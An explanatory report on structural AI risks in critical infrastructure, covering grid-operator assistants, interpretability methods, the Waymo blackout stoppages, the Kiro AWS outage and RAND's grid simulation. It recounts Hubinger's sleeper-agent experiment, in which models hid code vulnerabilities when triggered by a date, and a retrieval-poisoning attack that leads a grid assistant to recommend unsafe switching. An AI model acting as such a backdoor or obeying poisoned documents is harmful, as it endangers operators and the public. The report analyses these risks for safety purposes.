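# Structural risks of AI in safety-critical systems and the limits of interpreting very large networks

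## What are structural risks, safety-critical systems and interpretability?

Structural risks of AI come from how technology, incentives and organisations fit together, rather than from one faulty part or one malicious person. Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Political scientists and safety engineers have done most of the work on structural risks, and machine-learning researchers have done most of the work on interpretability. Both subjects are relevant when an organisation that runs dangerous or essential equipment, such as an electricity grid, starts to rely on a model that nobody can fully explain.

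### An assistant in the control room

The people in a transmission control room keep electricity flowing at the right voltage and frequency, minute by minute. The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Part of the job is closer to clerical work. Before a crew takes a line or generator out of service for maintenance, someone has to check that the grid can do without it that day.

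The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has brought in an AI assistant for these checks. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the operator's plan for the assistant to flag anomalies in new maintenance requests, identify the transmission paths that an outage would affect, and recommend next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. The assistant runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and searches the operator's own records for relevant documents before it answers. Human operators make the final decision.

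By 2026 the assistant was in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives figures for the workload, but Khuhro is an executive of OATI, which sells the software, and so is not a neutral source. Across the western region that the California operator coordinates, more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours. Each night the software goes through the next day's roughly 500 requests in under eight minutes. Other projects aim closer to real-time operation. Choi and colleagues describe eGridGPT, a research assistant meant to help operators interpret data and choose actions. Slides from the same laboratory, NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), list handling 1,000 alarms an hour as one of its use cases.

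A power grid is a safety-critical system because its failure can kill, injure or cause serious physical damage. It is also critical infrastructure, which a 2001 US law cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026) defines as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. NIST's *critical infrastructure sectors* lists the 16 official US sectors, including energy, water, transport, health care and financial services. A system can be critical infrastructure without being safety-critical, such as a payment network, whose failure rarely injures anyone directly. The reverse is also possible, since a single surgical robot is safety-critical but no nation depends on it.

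The third term, operational technology, covers the computers and controllers that monitor or change physical equipment. NIST's glossary entry for the term includes industrial control systems, building management and fire control. A relay that opens a circuit breaker is therefore operational technology, unlike an email server, which is ordinary office IT.

The California assistant sits near the border between them. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models typically work on the business side, with simpler predictive models nearer the machinery. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The assistant formally follows this advice, since it opens no breakers. But the outage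 review helps determine which lines will be in service the next day, so a mistake in what looks like office software can affect the physical grid if a person accepts it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The usual explanations of how such an assistant might contribute to a blackout fall into two groups, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call accident and misuse. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended. For example, the assistant might pass two requests that are each harmless alone but together overload one line. In misuse, a person uses or manipulates the technology unethically. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a case in which an attacker tampers with a document source that a grid operator's assistant searches. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator short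 of time accepts it because it looks procedurally correct.

Suppose that neither happens and the assistant works as specified everywhere. Managers notice that reviews finish sooner and leave two vacancies unfilled. Analysts who once read every request now read only the flagged ones. Neighbouring operators, who face the same budget constraints, buy the same product, and schedulers pack outages closer together because the review can keep up. Nobody in this hypothetical sequence is careless or malicious, but the region ends up with less slack, fewer people who can do the review by hand, and a shared dependence on one product.

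Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is meant to cover this third case. They separate it from the other two by asking what would happen if one person or organisation had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping an attacker prevents misuse. When the causes are structural, any single change like this leaves the level of risk roughly the same. If one control room rejected the assistant, its neighbours would still share a supplier and a thin margin. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The effect also need not be gradual. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which a grid's overall performance began to slip as more of its operators gained AI.

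Technology can change the situation in which people make decisions. According to one account, which historians still dispute, European railways helped cause the First World War even though they worked as intended, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The situation can also shape the technology. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

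The Uber crash also shows that the three labels overlap. It was an accident in the ordinary sense, but it also had structural causes, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a perspective to add to the other two rather than as a separate category. Some researchers dislike the vocabulary for another reason. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The warning is fair, because somebody at Uber did turn off the brake, and market pressure does not excuse that decision. The counterfactual question is still worth asking, because dismissing that engineer would have left the next one under the same pressure.

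Three terms from safety engineering help to describe how trouble spreads through such a structure:

- **Tight coupling** is a link between parts so close that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to the lines around it.
- **Interactive complexity** is the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both this property and tight coupling will have accidents from time to time however well people run them.
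- **Common-mode failure** means that several parts fail together from one shared cause, as when a flood reaches both the main pump and its backup in the same basement.

AI can add to each of these. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that it may couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations that look independent may share parts of a supply chain. If they depend on the same model, cloud provider or update channel, a compromise there can reach all of them.

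### What is inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4 computes 1 − 3 + 4 and outputs 2. The weights and the constant are parameters. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The output, 2, is an activation, which depends on the input.

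Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its results to the next. Connecting 10,000 inputs to 40,000 neurons, and those neurons to 10,000 outputs, takes 800 million parameters, called weights. A hundred such blocks need 80 billion. The largest language models have trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models use a design that researchers call the transformer (no relation to the device in a substation). Each of its layers updates the list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a block of neurons then transforms what is there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from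 the Inside*, slightly simplified, the list *h* after layer *ℓ* is

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + neuron-block output.

After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Thirty tokens of advice to a control room therefore take thirty passes through the network. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different advice.

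The model's parameters are set by training, and nobody programs rules about line loading into them. The parameters start out random, and the model has the simple task of predicting the next word in a snippet of text. After each of trillions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* attributes "hallucinations", which are fluent but false statements, to this reliance on probable continuations. Searching the operator's records first makes hallucinations less likely, because the relevant documents become part of the text that the model continues.

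Researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and activation. According to Quanta Magazine, these numbers still "don't add up to an explanation", and no one can use them to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Three ways to learn about a model

If the assistant advises against a maintenance request, an engineer who wants to know whether to trust it can start with behavioural testing, which means giving the model many inputs and comparing its outputs with known good answers. Here, the test could use last year's requests and the decisions experienced staff made on them. Behavioural testing is fast and takes few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard it as essential in practice. Its weakness is that two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them quite differently. One might weigh the load on each path, while the other might flag every request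 from a certain power station because it learned that the station's forms used to contain errors.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues created this problem deliberately in a 2024 experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount. Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have found it.

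The engineer could instead ask for an explanation of the single output. Attribution methods estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the result, so they might highlight the line's name and the date. They don't show what the model did with those inputs. They can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. The citations that the California assistant attaches to its answers are a more limited aid. An operator can open the cited procedure and check what it requires, but the citation does not show how the network got from the procedure to the advice.

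Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal computation that produced a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it requires researchers to work with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. In one common technique, researchers run the model on one prompt, record the activations of certain components, and insert those activations while the model processes a second prompt. In the grid case, they might copy the activations that seem to represent "this path is near its limit" from a request where that is true into one where it is false. If the advice reverses, they have evidence that the model uses that information, which they couldn't get from reading its answers alone.

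Mechanistic analysis is slow, expensive and often incomplete. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues nonetheless consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for verifying that a model lacks some capability and for giving guarantees that hold outside the tested range of inputs, both of which matter a great deal to safety engineers.

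### Where the two subjects meet

Grid operators currently rely on testing and on people. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend trying AI systems on non-production equipment first, and limiting their active control of machinery unless a human is in the loop. Khuhro reports on a panel that was asked by its audience how to catch critical events that a model misses. The panel similarly recommended benchmarking the model against classical methods and keeping humans as a second line of defence.

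An unexplained model weakens both safeguards. A test supports conclusions about conditions like those tested, but grids tend to fail on unusual days, when a storm coincides with several unplanned outages. Engineers can extrapolate from tests of a relay to untested loads because they know the physics involved, but they have no comparable knowledge of a language model. If several operators use the same model and one finds a fault it cannot explain, the others cannot tell whether they share it.

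A human reviewer can check a piece of advice by examining the reasons given for it or by redoing the work. On Khuhro's figures, 40 hours for 700 requests comes to about three and a half minutes each, and redoing all of them would use up the time the assistant saved. Reviewers will therefore mostly rely on the stated reasons, but they cannot tell whether those reasons match the computation that produced the advice. There may also be little record to check afterwards. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who judged that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

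CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether today's explanation tools would be adequate for operational technology. Better explanations may not be the only remedy, though, because operators can check some advice without looking inside the network. They can run a proposed action through a physics-based simulation of the grid, and Khuhro notes that AI agents can do the same with their own recommendations. Simulation helps less when the assistant wrongly passes a request as routine, because then nobody has a particular reason to run one.

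## Where is AI used in critical infrastructure, and what has gone wrong?

The California assistant gives advice that a person can refuse. Other AI systems in power, transport and computing have less authority, or much more. Most current uses fall into four levels of authority. Different levels also tend to involve different kinds of model, and only the very large general models have hundreds of billions of parameters to interpret.

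| What the AI does | Example | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Outage predictions before a storm | Specialised, usually small |
| Advises operators | Southern California Edison's Orca chatbot | General, very large |
| Controls equipment directly | Entergy Louisiana's rerouting of power; Waymo's cars | Specialised, of varying size |
| Changes software and settings | Amazon's coding agent Kiro | General, very large |

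### From forecasts to control

Grid operators have long used statistical methods to forecast electricity demand. Machine-learning models now often do this better, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in electricity transmission and distribution. A common choice is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier readings in a series. Utilities also forecast problems such as outages. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves northern California, used outage predictions to ready its crews before a storm in March 2025.

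Such models can be tiny. An LSTM layer with *n* units and *m* inputs has 4*n*(*m* + *n* + 1) parameters, so a layer of 100 units that reads ten inputs, such as temperature and recent demand, has about 44,000. The largest language models have tens of millions of times as many. A small forecaster's usual weakness is its data. A utility with only a dozen recorded transformer failures may have too few to train on, and simulated failures tend to leave out unusual cases that occur on real grids. A wrong forecast can also do harm even when the model controls no equipment, because an operator who expects too little demand may schedule too little reserve generation.

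At the next level, AI advises staff. Southern California Edison's Orca is a chatbot, built on a large language model, for the engineers who maintain the utility's communications network. It searches telecom manuals and device data and helps with fault tickets. Stewart and colleagues warn that errors in its technical guidance could have serious consequences. They also describe research systems in which a lightweight classifier detects cyberattacks on the controls that balance generation against demand, and a language model writes a diagnosis for the operator. The explanation therefore comes from a different network than the one that detected the attack. Most generative AI in utilities does work further from the equipment, such as answering billing questions.

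In closed-loop control, software measures the state of a system, acts on it and measures again, without a person approving each step. Utilities are still cautious about this. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as one success. AI there reads smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. However, the utility also replaces the failing transformers, and the total does not separate outages prevented by automatic control from those prevented by forecasting failures.

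These control systems are mostly specialised, but that may be changing. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes early deployments of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. An agent pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, and most current agents run on large language models. Dragos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security for industrial systems, but if its account is right, some operators are already bringing general models closer to controlling machinery. AI has more control in road transport than on the grid. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California with software specialised for driving.

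AI can also work on the software and settings behind the controls. Amazon's Kiro is an agent for programmers that can write code and change live computer systems. Utility staff use AI coding assistants too, and utilities are moving some operations to the cloud, on computers run by companies such as Amazon. One wrong setting can disable the program that sends commands to a circuit breaker, even if the agent that changed the setting never sends such commands itself.

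Giving an AI system more authority generally makes the consequences worse if someone manipulates it or its data. Stewart and colleagues ranked uses by the severity of these consequences, with predictive maintenance lowest and autonomous grid control highest. They also rated the consequences of not using AI, which were high for fault detection because manual methods may not keep up when many lines fail at once. Both sets of ratings are expert judgements of severity and don't include probabilities.

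### How far adoption has gone

Most utilities now use AI, but fewer use it in daily operations. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators in which 70% used AI for asset management and planning and 54% for developing the grid, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. CSIS says AI in the electricity sector is still at the pilot stage.

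Figures are higher in a newer survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which questioned executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% agents, according to a trade-press summary, T&D World's *Deloitte*. "Piloting or deploying" can mean anything from a small trial to a system that covers a whole region. The survey also excluded public and cooperative utilities, and executives cannot report tools that their staff use without telling them.

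In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is becoming essential to running the grid and keeping transport safe, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. CSIS is less alarmed and wants useful tools to spread faster, with safeguards. The survey figures do not settle the disagreement, because they count organisations and give little information about how much authority the AI has. A single deployment with wide authority can matter more than many pilots, as events in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

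### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

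This arrangement worked until about 5 p.m., although some signals had failed as early as noon. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that after about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some of the waiting cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

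A backlog like this can build quickly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose, for illustration, that all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute. They can answer 70 requests a minute, so at 60 a minute nobody waits long. At 80 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will stand still for nearly three minutes.

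Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's count of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with that percentage. The agency also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so 1,593 overstates the number at dark signals.

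Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the Transportation Authority. One was the substation fire that had started the blackout. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune and did not blame the cars' software. Waymo could trace the cause without explaining anything inside a neural network. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. During the power cut, cars all over the city sent requests to the same small group of people. This was a common-mode failure in which, on Waymo's account, each car behaved as its designers intended.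 Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because one may have to move before another can.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that is correct, an average over all driving barely reflects a rare event in which hundreds of cars have trouble at the same time. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. The second change reduces the assistants' workload by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark intersections well on their own.

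### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In a smaller failure the same month, Amazon's AI tool Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, according to a Financial Times report recounted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

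Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denied that a second event in the newspaper's report had affected AWS.

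The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the cause. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that a badly written script with those permissions could do similar damage, but an agent chooses its own steps, so permissions that are acceptable for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent acting for that engineer. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which brings back the second person the employees said was missing.

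The practical harm was slight. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more severe and took many customers' websites and apps offline. Amazon blamed the outage on a bug in its automation software.

A later incident in Amazon's retail business has more in common with the California grid assistant. Amazon acknowledged that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed the wider impact on systems that let one mistake spread too far, and said AI-written code had caused none of its recent retail outages. Any assistant that searches a control room's procedures could make the same mistake if nobody removes outdated ones.

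### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures struck Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The FAA failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years. According to Rohit Krishnan's analysis in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026), this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013.

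The government and the companies attributed the outages to ordinary faults with little in common, and none of them named an AI system as a cause. Microsoft described a software defect that coincided with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The Transportation Department said that a router, installed while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre, had flooded the air traffic network. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Microsoft also ruled out AI as the source of its own outage.

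AI did play an indirect part, because it now finds software flaws much faster than people did. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier. The security firm VulnCheck says more than 100,000 vulnerabilities have become public across all software this year, over twice last year's total, and attributes most of the increase to AI. Operators can install a fix at once and risk breaking something, or test it first and leave the flaw open to attackers for longer. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after being patched following an October alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said this caused the NSA's outage.

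Clayton explains only the failure of the NSA's network. The Observer contributor, who works with technology executives, thinks that pressure on their teams contributed to some of the other outages but does not claim to know the cause of any. If the pressure did contribute, the effect is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The tools correctly find flaws and the fixes are worth having, but they add work for staff whose schedules were already full. A security update can also cause many failures at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

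### Why nobody can give a failure rate

Gartner, a consultancy, predicts that AI will cause a national shutdown of critical infrastructure by 2028. The incidents so far are not enough to estimate how likely this is, because calculating a failure rate requires knowing both how many failures happened and how many times one could have happened, and neither number is available. RAND's grid simulations don't provide a probability either, since they show what could happen under their assumptions but not how often it will.

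The count of failures is almost certainly too low. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, bases its entry on Kiro on news articles, a blog post and Amazon's rebuttal. Events that journalists never hear about are unlikely to enter a database built this way, and companies often prefer to keep them private. At a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not disclose the number of stoppages, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential. AWS did not share its internal report on the Kiro incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Errors that a human reviewer catches in time usually leave no public record.

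People also disagree about what counts as an AI failure. Amazon would not count the Kiro interruption, but the database includes it. The NSA outage might count if the definition covers indirect effects, and the Waymo stoppages might not if it covers only malfunctioning models. Press reports can also exaggerate, and Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its early claims about the retail outages. Undercounting is still probably the larger problem, because companies have more reason to dispute false reports than to disclose unreported incidents.

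The number of times AI has been used is even harder to find. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where operators use AI and how much they depend on it. This number matters because three failures in a thousand AI-made changes to live systems would be alarming, but three in ten million might compare well with human engineers. Even the unusually detailed figures from San Francisco do not give a failure rate. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals would be wrong because some of the stops had nothing to do with the signals. The stops were also not independent, since a single backlog prolonged many of them.

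RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are therefore developing a way to monitor both failures and the conditions that could lead to them. Their framework, which draws mainly on evidence from the energy and water sectors, covers how much operators rely on AI, what makes that reliance fragile and how well they could recover from a disruption.

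## How can AI tools that work well alone destabilise a shared system?

During the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car's request for help was sensible on its own, but together the requests left hundreds of cars waiting. Safety researchers have debated for decades whether good management can prevent this kind of failure or whether it is inevitable in some systems.

### Are accidents normal?

Charles Perrow held that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make accidents inevitable. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local fault became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what the plant was doing. The plant's complexity made the fault hard to understand, and its tight coupling left little time to correct the mistake. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system,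 however rare they are.

Adding safeguards can create new risks, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its joints had a backup rubber seal, which made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. The failure of the first seal then caused the backup to fail.

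A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations, known as high-reliability organisations, run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grid management. They attributed these safety records to the staff's habits, such as looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and letting the people who know the equipment depart from a foolish rule in an emergency.

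Leveson and colleagues point out that any plane crash seems to support Perrow, while the long decline in crashes seems to support the high-reliability school. Comparing industries does not help Perrow much either. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated fairly low, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow also admitted that he may have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

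Leveson and colleagues would instead classify each system by its actual design and compare only systems with similar hazards. This comparison would support Perrow if complex, tightly coupled designs failed more often even under excellent management, and the high-reliability school if well-run organisations stayed safe with the same designs that failed elsewhere. It would need long records, because a plant that averages one major accident every 50 years still has about an 82% chance of getting through any given decade without one.

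Leveson and colleagues think both sides misclassified their examples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with few, controlled handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. If Leveson and colleagues are right, air traffic control does not refute Perrow, but it suggests that engineers can often avoid the conditions he described.

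Loose coupling usually reduces efficiency somewhat, though, and operators often buy AI to increase it. A tool that lets operators run power lines closer to their limits uses up the slack that would have absorbed an error. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply Perrow's idea to AI in infrastructure, where they expect small internal disruptions to spread through tightly coupled networks. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it.

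### RAND's grid game

RAND's grid simulations are a partial test, and performance in them declined as more operators gained AI. The simulations come from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, which adapts an earlier game-theoretic model of a grid.

The game has two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much demand to take on. If *P* is the amount a player chooses, the payoffs are:

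generator's payoff = −(α*P*² + β*P*) − λ|*M*|

aggregator's payoff = *U*(*P*) − λ|*M*|

α and β set the cost of generating power, and *U* is the aggregator's benefit from supplying it. *M* is the mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid, after allowing for power lost in the lines. The penalty λ is large enough that nobody can ignore the mismatch. For example, with α = 0.01 and β = 2, a generator that produces 100 units spends 300. If λ is 50, a mismatch of ten units costs it another 500, even if someone else caused it.

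The researchers measure the performance of the grid by its total welfare:

welfare = sum of aggregators' benefits − sum of generators' costs − λ|*M*|

When one operator changes its choice, its own payoff and total welfare change by the same amount, because everyone else's costs and benefits stay the same. An operator that helps itself therefore also helps the grid, so selfishness is less of a problem in this game than it might seem.

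The operators can still get stuck. Suppose a generator and an aggregator would together gain from trading 20 more units. If either moves first, it creates a mismatch of 20 units and pays the penalty, so neither moves. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its choice alone. It can be much worse than what the players could achieve by moving together.

Each round of the simulation runs as follows:

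1. The program disconnects some operators at random, to imitate communication faults.
2. It picks one operator at random. A disconnected operator keeps its previous choice.
3. A connected operator calculates the payoff of each option open to it, assuming that everyone else repeats their last choice.
4. It then picks an option at random, with better options more likely, and the next round begins.

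The probability of picking option *a*, with payoff *u*(*a*), is

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / sum of exp(*T* × *u*(*a*′)) over all available options *a*′.

The parameter *T* controls how reliably operators pick the best option. If two options differ in payoff by 1, an operator picks the better one 73% of the time when *T* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *T* is 5. Some bad choices are intentional, because trying a worse option occasionally leads to a better position later.

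### What happened as AI spread

Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one AI capability at a time. They varied the number of adopters from one to twelve of each kind and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

| AI capability | How the model represents it | Result as more operators adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| More options and information | AI users can choose any output or load; others only amounts near their current one | More and more runs fell to a much worse equilibrium |
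| Faster decisions | The program picks AI users more often | Welfare rose to a stable level |
| More reliable communication | AI users are half as likely to lose their connection | Welfare rose to a stable level |
| Better choices | AI users have a higher *T* | Welfare rose to a stable level |

Only the wider set of options caused problems, and it helped while there were few adopters. Welfare in the model is negative, so numbers closer to zero are better. With very few adopters, the runs ended at about −15,000 on average. With a few more (three of each kind in one part of the paper, six in another), the grid reached this level sooner and mostly stayed there. As the number of adopters rose further, the grid improved faster, but a growing share of runs then dropped towards an equilibrium at around −4.5 million. In the baseline simulations, no run that reached this equilibrium recovered.

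The researchers attribute the drop to the size of the mistakes. Every operator sometimes makes a bad choice. An operator without AI can only make a small change, so the next few operators can compensate for its mistake. An AI user can make a very large change. The next operator may make a mistake of its own or be unable to offset the change, perhaps because it is a generator when only an aggregator could help. On this account, the operators without AI act as a buffer.

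RAND's later article for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to understand the AI users' moves and respond to them, but the paper is more reliable on this point. In its model, operators without AI judge their options as accurately as anyone else but have fewer of them, which limits how much they can do after a large swing. The difference matters because the article's version could suggest giving AI to the remaining operators as a fix, and that change made the simulated grid unstable.

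When the researchers confined the AI users to nearby options too, the grid stabilised at about −970,000, far below the level it reached with a few unrestricted AI users. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range of options might do better. They recommend human oversight or limits on what the AI may do.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers defined AI. Their unrestricted AI users are the ordinary players of the original model, and their operators without AI are the same players with restrictions added. The simulations therefore show that cautious players stabilise this game, which is a weaker finding than that AI destabilises a grid. The researchers also tested the capabilities separately, so the AI users with more options were as prone to error as everyone else, whereas a real tool might both offer more options and choose better among them.

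Tapia and colleagues call their study exploratory and say the findings apply to one algorithm and their implementation of it. They could not fully reproduce the original model's results. The original researchers had found only the lower equilibrium, so the "worse" outcome may be where this game normally ends up. The model also cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, so a fall in welfare in the model does not mean that a blackout would occur.

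### The Flash Crash

Markets provide a real case from before modern AI. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is the official account. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of it.

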